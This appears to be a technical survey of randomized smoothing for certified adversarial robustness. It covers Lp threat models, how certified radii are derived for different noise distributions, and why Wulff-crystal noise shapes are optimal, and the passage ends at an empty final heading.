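# Noise distributions for L1, L0, L-infinity and other threat models in randomized smoothing

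## Threat models and the guarantee that smoothing gives

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable under small changes to the input. It runs an ordinary classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the class that wins the vote. When the vote is lopsided enough, the vote counts can be used to calculate a distance within which no change to the input can alter the winner. The calculation uses only these counts, so the method works for a network of any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise and changes of bounded Euclidean length. Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of change, mostly by replacing the Gaussian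 noise with other distributions.

Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimizer to look for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and for every network they studied they found one that was hard to see. Random changes did far less damage, and smoothing exploits this difference. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 made handwritten digits nearly unreadable, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

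Current models are still vulnerable to small changes in their input. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with full access to its weights. They changed each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range. In 38% of 469 image pairs, the model then named the attacker's object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original object was.

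Stronger attacks have broken most proposed defences. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists three classes that have held up: training on adversarial examples, formal verification and randomized smoothing. It also notes that smoothing reduces accuracy.

### Threat models and the size of a change

A threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The textbook chapter on robustness in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the way of measuring a change, and the limit on it, part of the definition of an adversarial example. A bare claim that a classifier is "robust" therefore leaves out half the information. Write δ for the change, a list of d numbers with one entry for each input value. Four sizes are in common use:

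- The L0 size is the number of values that the change touches.
- The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary Euclidean length.
- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value.

A 32 by 32 colour image, the format of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1.

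| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 2/255 | 3,072 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One whole pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

In the L1 norm, the faint change in the first row is 24 times as large as the single-value change, but it is less than half as large in L2 and less than a hundredth as large in L-infinity. A classifier can be robust to one of these changes but not the other.

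Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested three attacks with an L1 budget of 4 on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacks changed the predictions for 89 to 97% of the images that had been classified correctly. L1 attacks tend to spend their budget on a few large changes, so the researchers then capped the change to each value. With caps between 8/255 and 32/255, every attack kept at least 95% of its success because it could spread the same budget over more values. An L1 certificate has to cover both concentrated and diffuse changes.

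Norms are also only a proxy for what people care about. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, and that two changes of equal L-infinity size can differ in whether they preserve the true label. Once the radius is large enough to include changes that alter the true label, a constant prediction is wrong for some inputs within it.

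Several threats do not fit an Lp norm. In a patch attack, the attacker changes one connected region of limited size, as with stickers on a road sign. In a transformation attack, the attacker rotates, shifts or recolours the whole image, and the limit applies to the angle or the distance. In a Wasserstein attack, the attacker moves brightness between pixels, and the limit applies to the total of each amount moved times the distance it moves. In text and other sequences, the attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes items. An Lp certificate rarely helps with these attacks, because even shifting a sharply textured photograph by one pixel can change a large share of its values by a lot.

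A full threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the attacker knows the model and the clean input but not the random draws that the defender will make. The paper also points out that the defender receives the altered input, so the certificate must cover changes from that input back to the clean one. The direction makes no difference for norms, but it does for sequences, where a defender worried about insertions needs a certificate against deletions.

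### The vote and the Gaussian radius

Call the ordinary classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over random copies of the input x:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + ε) = c )

Here ε is the noise, and the distribution it comes from is the smoothing distribution. The probability of the winning class A is the top-class probability, p_A. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value, Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every change with L2 size below

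r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. This r is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and one of 0.99 gives 1.16. At p_A = 1/2 the radius is zero. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be any function at all.

The formula r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is a simplification. The full version, r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class. Nearly everyone sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one other class, which makes the two formulas agree. This is always safe, and it shrinks the certified radius only slightly when p_A is high. The radius shrinks more in a close vote among many classes. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula gives 0.55σ and the short one gives 0.25σ.

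### Bounding p_A from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' version, which most later work copies, has four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count the number k on which the base classifier returns A.
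3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return A and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must use new samples, because a class may win the first batch partly by luck, and reusing those votes would bias the bound.

Step 3 normally uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes out of n is exactly α. For any smaller p, a count this high would have probability below α. Software computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, the form that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives.

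The bound is highest when all n copies vote for A. The chance of that is pⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives p = α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so no input can get a Gaussian radius above 3.8σ at those settings. This limit rises very slowly with n, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Sample size matters less for radii well below the limit. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) approximates the bound as p_A − z·√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z is about 3.1 for α = 0.001. If p_A is 0.9, then 100,000 copies give a radius of about 1.26σ and 1,000 copies give about 1.1σ, compared with 1.28σ if p_A were known exactly.

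According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours with 100,000 copies of each image. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 copies and α = 0.05, which takes much less compute but lowers the ceiling on the certified radius to just under 3σ.

The count k must be out of all the noisy copies, including any that the system discards. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure and vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the certified radius can be too large if only the kept copies are counted. If a system discards 90% of the copies and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, the reported share is 0.9, but the theorem covers the event that a copy is kept and assigned to that class, which has probability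 0.09. In their one-dimensional example, the share among the kept copies gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction flips at 0.10. They also found real label changes inside such radii for a published filter. Dividing by the total number of copies corrects the certificate without changing the prediction.

### Certified accuracy, and what a radius leaves open

Researchers compare smoothed classifiers by their certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best classifiers reached 49% at L2 radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. An L2 change of size 1.0 is enough to move one input value by its full range, or a thousand values by 8/255 each. Larger radii call for larger σ, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 had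 an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one that did best at 3.0 had 44%.

A certified radius guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not the current prediction is correct. An input that an attacker has already altered can therefore be certified for the wrong class. A classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere certifies every input but is useless. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test at L2 radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70% of the images, but only 56% were both certified and correct, so 14% had a valid guarantee on a wrong prediction.

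An abstention or a small certified radius means only that the votes were not enough to rule out an attack, not that an attack exists.

### Carrying a certificate from one norm to another

A certificate for one norm implies certificates for others, because the norms bound each other. For any change to d values, the L2 size is at most the L1 size and at most √d times the L-infinity size. An L2 radius r therefore covers every change with L1 size below r and every change with L-infinity size below r/√d. If the values lie between 0 and 1, no value can change by more than 1, so the L1 size is at most the number of changed values. An L1 radius r then covers any change to fewer than r values.

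| Certificate in hand | L1 changes covered | L2 changes covered | L-infinity changes covered | Changed values covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 radius r | r | r/√d | r/d | fewer than r |
| L2 radius r | r | r | r/√d | fewer than r² |
| L-infinity radius r, below 1 | r | r | r | none |

The last column holds only for inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Someone who measures the radius after rescaling the pixels, say to unit variance, has to convert it back first. For any p of 2 or more, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the Lp radius as the Gaussian L2 radius divided by d^(1/2 − 1/p).

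These conversions are sound, but they can shrink the certified radius a lot. On a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, so an L2 radius of 1 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.018, which is between 4/255 and 5/255. A better conversion cannot recover the loss. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation with L2 norm greater than r, there is some base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed prediction flips. The set that Gaussian noise certifies from p_A alone is therefore exactly an L2 ball, and r/√d is the half-width of the largest cube inside it.

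### Why a new threat model needs new work

Every radius comes from comparing two distributions of noisy inputs, one around x and one around x + δ. The defender knows how the base classifier votes on the first and must assume the worst about its votes on the second. If the distributions overlap heavily, A still wins in the worst case. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the condition for any noise and any set of allowed changes: for every allowed shift, no region with probability 1 − p_A under the first distribution may have probability 1/2 or more under the second. The worst shift depends on the set of allowed changes, and the overlap depends on the noise, so changing either means solving the problem again. Yang, Duan and colleagues remark that each new norm had taken substantial effort.

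Gaussian noise is often a poor choice for other threat models. Suppose the attacker may set one value of the image to anything, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. Changing that value from 0 to 1 shifts the mean of the noisy copies by four standard deviations. This exceeds the 3.8σ ceiling, so even 100,000 unanimous votes would not certify the prediction against this attack. If the defender instead hides a random 95% of the values in each copy, the attacked value is hidden in 95% of the copies, and the attack has no effect on those copies, whatever its size. Additive noise suits rotations even less, because the change a rotation makes to each pixel depends on the image. The natural random alteration for that threat model is a random rotation.

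## Deriving a certified radius from a given noise distribution

The worst-case argument behind a certified radius is the same for any noise distribution. Among all base classifiers consistent with the measured p_A, the worst case for a given shift of the input is the one whose probability of returning class A under noise drops the most. The radius is the size of the smallest allowed shift that lowers this worst-case probability to one half. Computing the probability directly requires an integral over thousands of dimensions, and the published methods differ mainly in how they avoid it.

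### The worst base classifier

With x as the origin, noisy copies of x have density q(z), and noisy copies of an attacked input x + v have density q(z − v). The base classifier returns a class other than A on a share 1 − p_A of the noisy copies of x. In the worst case, these are the copies for which the ratio q(z − v)/q(z) is largest.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst-case set of noise samples not classified as A. This set contains the points z with the highest ratios q(z − v) / q(z), the factor by which the shift v multiplies the density at z, up to a total probability of 1 − p_A under q. No other region with that probability under q has a higher probability after the shift, because the points outside the set have ratios no higher than those inside it.

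Suppose, for example, that the copies fall into only four groups:

| Group | Probability before the shift | Probability after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

If p_A is 0.9, the losing share of 0.1 covers all of group 1 and a third of group 2. After the shift, these copies make up 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 of the total, so A still wins. If p_A is 0.75, the losing share of 0.25 covers groups 1 and 2 and a sixth of group 3. After the shift, these copies make up 0.55 of the total, so the prediction can flip.

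For Gaussian noise the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v, so the losing region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A shift of length r moves the copies r closer to that boundary, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). With p_A = 0.9 and r = σ, that is 61%. The share reaches one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the Gaussian radius. Cohen and colleagues also show that for a two-class linear base classifier this radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. Apart from sampling error, any slack in a two-class Gaussian certificate therefore comes from the network's boundary not being flat.

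Yang and colleagues call the quantity in this calculation the growth function:

G(p, v) = the largest probability that a region can have after the shift v, if its probability was p before

The certificate holds if G(1 − p_A, v) is below 1/2 for every allowed shift v. Gaussian noise is the same in all directions, but most noise is not, so solving the problem for one convenient direction generally gives only an upper bound on the radius. A valid derivation must also show, usually by a symmetry argument, that no other direction is worse.

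The recipe also works with discrete noise, which Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used against L0 attackers in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. The ratio then takes a limited number of values, so the outcomes fall into groups as in the table above. Lee, Yuan and colleagues also obtained larger radii for base classifiers known to be decision trees, because the search for the worst case then covers fewer classifiers.

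### Look-up tables for symmetric noise

A level set is a surface on which the density is constant. For Gaussian noise the level sets are spheres, and for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the L-infinity size of z, they are the surfaces of cubes. Yang and colleagues' level-set method uses this geometry to find the losing region. A point on the level set where q equals t belongs to the losing region if the shifted density there is at least t/κ, where κ sets the cut-off ratio. This means the point lies inside a second, shifted ball or cube. For spheres, the points that qualify form a cap, whose area has a known formula. Adding up the caps over all values of t takes far less computation than the original integral.

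For noise with spherical level sets and an L2 attacker, the procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of radii.
2. For each radius, shift the noise by that distance along the first axis, and search for the κ at which the losing region has probability exactly 1/2 after the shift.
3. Store the probability that this region had before the shift.
4. To certify an input, return the largest radius in the table whose stored probability is at least 1 − p_A.

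The table depends on the noise and the number of dimensions but not on the classifier, so it can be computed once and used for every model. The result is as tight as the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows. But the method needs level sets as regular as balls or cubes, and it usually produces a list of numbers instead of a formula.

### Adding up small steps

Yang and colleagues' differential method covers many more distributions. It starts from very small shifts. Let s(p) be the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can gain probability, per unit of shift in the chosen norm. (Yang and colleagues write it as Φ(p), the symbol that usually means the normal distribution function.) As the attacker moves the input away from x in a straight line, the losing share climbs from 1 − p_A towards 1/2, and when it stands at p it climbs no faster than s(p). Covering a small interval dp therefore takes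 a shift of at least dp/s(p), and the whole climb takes at least

R = ∫ dp / s(p), with p running from 1 − p_A to 1/2

The calculation is like finding the shortest time for a drive when the speed limit changes along the road.

To find s(p), we write the density as proportional to exp(−ψ(z)). When the input moves a small distance in direction u, the density at z grows at the relative rate u·∇ψ(z). The fastest-growing region of probability p consists of the points where this rate is highest. The rate is linear in u, so only the corners of the norm's unit ball need checking. For L1, these corners change a single input value.

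Noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), set against an L1 attacker, shows the method at work:

1. Here ψ(z) = ‖z‖∞/λ. Its gradient is zero except in the coordinate with the largest absolute value, where it is +1/λ or −1/λ according to the sign of that coordinate.
2. All corners are alike by symmetry, so let the attacker increase the first input value. The growth rate at z is +1/λ if the first coordinate is the largest and positive, which has probability 1/(2d). It is −1/λ if the first coordinate is the largest and negative, also with probability 1/(2d). Everywhere else it is 0.
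3. A losing region with probability of at least 1/(2d) can take in all the points with rate +1/λ, and must fill up with points whose rate is 0. Its total rate is s(p) = 1/(2dλ), whatever the value of p.
4. The integral is then the length of the climb, p_A − 1/2, divided by this constant rate:

R = 2dλ(p_A − 1/2)

For a fixed λ, this radius grows with the number of dimensions d, but keeping the standard deviation of the noise in each value at σ requires λ to be about √3·σ/d. The radius is then about 3.46σ(p_A − 1/2) in any large dimension, or 1.39σ at p_A = 0.9.

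Step 3 assumed a losing share of at least 1/(2d), so the formula is exact for this method only up to p_A = 1 − 1/(2d). Above that point, Yang and colleagues derive a slightly larger radius, λ(d − 1) + λ·log(1/(2d(1 − p_A))). On CIFAR-10 this point is p_A = 0.99984, and 100,000 unanimous votes give a p_A slightly above it. Even then, the two radii differ by less than one part in ten thousand. The simple formula gives the smaller radius, so it is safe for every p_A.

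### Independent noise against L1 attackers

The same method yields a short and general theorem. Suppose that the noise in each input value is independent, with a density proportional to exp(−φ(t)), where φ is convex and symmetric around zero. Such a density is called log-concave. Yang and colleagues prove that the certified L1 radius is

R = CDF⁻¹(p_A)

where CDF is the cumulative distribution function of the noise in a single value. The radius is the number that the noise in one value stays below with probability p_A, and the dimension does not enter at all.

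The proof is short. When the attacker moves the first input value, the growth rate at z is φ′(z₁), which never falls as z₁ increases because φ is convex. The worst losing region is therefore everything beyond some point c along the first axis. Its rate s(p) equals the one-value density at c, and substituting this makes the integral equal c. The radius is tight because a base classifier that splits the space at c along that axis makes the smoothed prediction flip at exactly that distance. The theorem covers Gaussian noise, Laplace noise (radius λ·log(1/(2(1 − p_A)))), and uniform noise between −λ and λ (radius 2λ(p_A − 1/2)).

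The differential method needs an extra step for uniform noise, because the density drops abruptly to zero at its edge and has no gradient there. Yang and colleagues handle such densities by adding the rate at which a shift carries probability across the edge.

Without log-concavity, the quantile can overstate the radius. For example, independent noise with density proportional to exp(−√|t|) has heavier tails, and its 0.9 quantile is 8.97. Suppose a base classifier returns another class whenever the first value of the noisy copy is between about 5 and 11.7 above its original clean value. Its p_A is 0.9, but raising the clean value by 8 gives the other class 54% of the vote. For this noise, the worst region for a small shift is next to the centre instead of in the tail, and Yang and colleagues' formula for such densities gives a radius of only 1.95.

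The differential method can give a radius smaller than the best possible one if the worst region changes as the attacker moves. Its integral in effect allows a new worst classifier at every step, whereas a real classifier stays fixed. In high dimensions the loss can be negligible. Yang and colleagues compared the differential radii with the exact level-set radii for noise with density proportional to exp(−√d·‖z‖₂), where ‖z‖₂ is the L2 norm of z. The differential radii were very slightly smaller in 2 and 4 dimensions, and the two curves were indistinguishable in 32 and 1,024.

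### The Lipschitz argument

The differential method generalizes an earlier proof by Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They proved that under Gaussian noise the smoothed probability of a class changes by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, per unit of L2 distance. This limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz bound. Dividing p_A − 1/2 by it gives a valid radius, but one that never exceeds 0.63σ, even when p_A is close to 1.

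Part of that loss comes from a slope bound that is larger than necessary. The votes lie between 0 and 1, so only the noise on one side of x can count in the attacker's favour, and a bound of 0.40/σ is enough. More of it comes from using the same bound everywhere, because the probability can change this fast only near a tie. At a losing share of 0.01, the true limit on the slope is about 15 times lower.

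Salman and colleagues therefore also showed that the slope of Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability is at most 1/σ everywhere, which recovers the full Gaussian radius. The argument works for any function with values between 0 and 1, so it is useful for models that do not output a class. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies it to a robustness score for an encoder network's internal features.

### Bounds from the distance between two distributions

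Another family of methods replaces the search for the worst region with a single measure of how far apart the two distributions of copies are. Pick any positive number β, and let H(β) be the total amount by which the shifted density exceeds β times the original one:

H(β) = ∫ max(0, q(z − v) − β·q(z)) dz

Any region's probability after the shift is at most β times its probability before, plus H(β). So A keeps its majority if

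β(1 − p_A) + H(β) < 1/2

Every β gives a valid test, and the best β gives the exact Neyman–Pearson bound. In the four-group example with p_A = 0.9, β = 2 gives the exact value, 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Setting β = 1 gives a looser bound of 0.4, which is still enough to certify. Information theorists call H(β) the hockey-stick divergence.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive an equivalent formula by minimizing the attacked vote over all functions with values between 0 and 1 whose average over the clean copies equals p_A. β is the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint. When symmetry identifies the worst shift, only a search over β remains. The result is tight if the same shift is worst for every β, and they report that this is true in all the cases they study, including the Gaussian and Laplace radii.

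Fixing β at 1 gives the overlap argument. H(1) is the share of one distribution that does not overlap the other, and the certificate holds if that share is below p_A − 1/2. This certificate is exact for uniform noise on any shape, because every point in the overlap has likelihood ratio 1. For other noise, it works well only when p_A is close to 1/2.

The oldest certificates correspond to β = e^ε. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, added a layer of random noise to a network and picked the class with the highest average score over repeated draws. Differential privacy, a standard from data protection, requires that a small change to the input multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. This is the inequality above with δ in place of H(β). For Laplace noise and an L1 shift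 of size r, ε is r/λ and δ is zero, and applying the inequality to the losing share gives the exact Laplace radius. For Gaussian noise the privacy bound is much looser, and the radius that Lecuyer and colleagues proved is far smaller than Cohen and colleagues' radius.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) derived a tighter certified radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* using the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two distributions are by averaging a power α of their ratio. Running noisy copies of an input through a classifier cannot increase this divergence. They calculated the smallest divergence that could change the top class, given the shares of the copies assigned to the top two classes. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a shift of L2 size r produces a divergence of αr²/(2σ²), so the prediction cannot change when this is below the minimum.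 They chose the α that gives the largest radius.

The table gives the Gaussian radius that each argument yields for two classes, in units of σ:

| Argument | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson (exact) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Rényi divergence, best α | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Overlap (β = 1) | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Constant slope of 0.40/σ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

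The Rényi bound loses about a fifth of the radius throughout. The overlap and constant-slope bounds lose almost nothing when the top-class probability is 0.6, but nearly half the radius when it is 0.99, where the large radii are.

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) brought these bounds into one framework, using a general class of measures called f-divergences. Their method replaces the set of shifted distributions with the larger set of all distributions within a given divergence of the original. It certifies an input if no vote shares within the divergence limit of the measured ones put the runner-up ahead of A. Checking this is a small convex problem that depends on the noise and the threat model only through the divergence limits. Using all the hockey-stick divergences gives an exact answer, but they are hard to compute for most noise. Yang and colleagues found the practical version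 too loose outside the Gaussian case, and noted that it still requires deriving the divergence limits by hand for each pair of noise and norm.

### Where the looser bounds earn their place

Divergence bounds are being used again for threat models where the exact likelihood ratio is too hard to compute. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify against attackers who corrupt training examples. Their defence trains thousands of models, each on a random sample of the training set with noise added, and combines their predictions by vote. If each model trains on k examples drawn from n, the smoothing distribution is a mixture of n^k components, so sorting outcomes by likelihood ratio is usually intractable.

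Rose and Oprea bound the divergence of each part separately and then average the bounds. The bound for a part depends only on how many of its k examples are corrupted, so k + 1 cases cover all n^k parts. Suppose the attacker corrupts 1% of the training set, changing each example by at most σ in L2, and each model trains on 100 examples. The number of corrupted examples in a model's sample follows a binomial distribution with mean 1. Averaging the Gaussian non-overlap over this distribution gives at most 0.29, so a p_A above 0.79 certifies the prediction. Without the Gaussian noise, 63% of the samples contain a corrupted example, and even a unanimous vote would not certify the prediction.

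In their experiments on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, the attacker could also alter the test image. The method kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, whereas an earlier defence that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling fell to a trivial level once more than 0.5% was poisoned. The framework also reproduces several earlier exact certificates, so its certificates are not always loose. Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences where they can compute them, and say Rényi divergences are easier to combine when there are several independent sources of noise. For uniform noise, they obtain only a loose bound.

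*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also relies on a divergence bound, which it solves by Lagrangian duality. In this paper, the randomness affects the network's weights as well as its input.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Tight? | What it covers | Work for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson directly | Yes | Noise with a simple likelihood ratio, including discrete noise | A derivation by hand |
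| Level sets | Yes | Noise with ball- or cube-shaped level sets | A program that fills a table for each dimension |
| Differential method | For independent log-concave noise against L1; otherwise sometimes slightly loose | Most additive noise, any norm | Some algebra, or a numerical integral |
| Dual with a search over β | Yes, if one shift is worst for every β | Noise for which the worst shift is known | A one-dimensional search |
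| Overlap or constant slope | For uniform noise (overlap); otherwise only near a tie | Almost any noise | One integral |
| Rényi and other f-divergences | Usually not | Mixtures and combined sources of noise | A divergence bound for each part |

For additive noise and a norm-bounded attacker, the differential method is usually the place to start because it gives a formula that others can check. If the noise has spherical or cubic level sets, the level-set table shows how much smaller the formula's radius is than the tight one. The divergence method makes sense when the randomization has several stages.

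The exact bounds remain the default for ordinary smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the closed Gaussian form for L1 and L2 attackers and refer to Yang and colleagues' method for other noise. They need the growth function because they bound how often a substitute for the certificate that takes less computation wrongly approves an input. If this happens with probability p on clean inputs, an L2 shift of size r can raise the probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). At p = 0.05 and r = σ/2, the limit is about 0.13.

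## Choosing the shape of the noise for a given norm

The methods above turn a noise distribution into a radius, but the defender still has to choose the distribution. For L1, L2 and L-infinity attackers, Yang and colleagues proved that the best shape of noise when the vote is close is the Wulff crystal, a shape from the physics of crystals. This result is easiest to see with uniform noise, where the calculation depends only on how much a shape overlaps with a shifted copy of itself.

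### What a shift costs uniform noise

Take noise that is uniform on a set S of volume 1. When the attacker shifts the input by v, the noisy copies fill the shifted set S + v, and part of it sticks out of the original S. The defender's votes contain no information about that part, because no noisy copy of x ever lands there. The worst base classifier returns another class on all of it, so a losing share p can grow to

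G(p, v) = p + Vol( (S + v) \ S )

with a maximum of 1. Here (S + v) \ S is the part that sticks out. For a convex S and a small shift, its volume is the length of v times the area of the shadow that S casts when light shines along v.

Let the loss rate of S be the largest such volume per unit of shift in the attacker's norm. The certified radius is then at least (p_A − 1/2) divided by the loss rate, so the best S has the lowest loss rate. As in the differential method, the loss rate can be found by checking only the corners of the attacker's unit ball.

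In two dimensions, the loss is the length of the shape's shadow in the direction of the attack times the L2 length of the step. Consider a square with sides along the axes, a disc, and a diamond (the same square turned by 45 degrees), each with area 1. An L1 attacker does best by moving along one axis. In that direction, the square's shadow has length 1, the disc's 1.13 (its diameter), and the diamond's 1.41 (its diagonal). An L-infinity attacker can change both values at once, which is a diagonal step with L2 length 1.41. The square's shadow is longest in this direction, at 1.41, so its loss is 1.41 × 1.41 = 2, while the diamond's is shortest, at 1, so its loss is 1.41.

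| Shape with area 1 | Loss rate against L1 | Loss rate against L2 | Loss rate against L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | **1.00** | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Disc | 1.13 | **1.13** | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | **1.41** |

Each of the three noise shapes is the best choice against one norm. The diamond, which is the unit ball of the L1 norm, is the worst of the three against an L1 attacker.

### The Wulff crystal

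The best shape is the Wulff crystal of the attacker's unit ball, scaled to the desired volume. To build the crystal, the ball's corners are treated as vectors and added together in every combination that gives each corner a coefficient between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, the L1 ball has corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the sums fill a square. The L-infinity ball has corners (±1, ±1), and the sums fill a diamond. For the L2 ball, every boundary point counts as a corner, and the result is again a ball.

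The name comes from the physicist George Wulff, who proposed in 1901 that a crystal takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume. A crystal's surface energy depends on which way each face points, whereas a soap bubble is round because its surface energy is the same in every direction.

The proof that the crystal is optimal has three steps:

1. The loss at the worst corner is at least the average loss over all corners.
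2. That average is a surface energy. A piece of surface facing direction n costs half the average of |n·v| over the corners v. A classical theorem shows that the Wulff crystal minimizes this energy among all shapes of the same volume, convex or not.
3. The corners of the ball are interchangeable by symmetry, so the crystal loses the same amount at every corner. Its worst loss equals its average loss, and no other shape can do better.

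### The answers in high dimension

The crystal for L1 is a cube in any number of dimensions, and the crystal for L2 is a ball. The crystal for L-infinity is a diamond in two dimensions. In three dimensions it is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. In higher dimensions it has no simpler description than the sum of line segments used to construct it (such a sum is called a zonotope). For a CIFAR-10 image the sum has 2³⁰⁷¹ segments, and Yang and colleagues describe the shape as hard to sample from.

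A ball is a good substitute. In every dimension the L-infinity crystal fits between two balls whose radii differ by a factor of √2, and the ball's loss rate approaches the crystal's as the dimension grows. Yang and colleagues got this last result from a partly heuristic calculation, which they checked numerically. Their formulas give these loss rates for shapes of volume 1 in 3,072 dimensions:

| Shape | Against L1 | Against L2 | Against L-infinity |
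|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| Ball | 1.65 | 1.65 | 91 |
| Cross-polytope (the L1 ball) | 2.71 | 2.71 | 120 |

A bad match between noise shape and norm does far more harm than in two dimensions. A cube is the best shape against L1 but loses 34 times as fast as a ball against L-infinity. The ball is never far from the best of the three, so Gaussian noise is a reasonable default if the attacker's norm is uncertain. Even the best L-infinity entry is large, because dimension sets a limit that holds for every shape.

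*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It proves lower bounds, for any additive noise, on how large the biggest noise value must be on average to reach a given level of robustness. Gaussian noise is within a factor of order √(log d) of the bound for both L2 and L-infinity, while exponential noise exceeds the L-infinity bound by a factor of order √d. The paper's definition of robustness, based on Rényi divergence, is stricter than the usual one, so noise far above the bound could still give a decent certificate under the usual definition.

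### What the theorem leaves open

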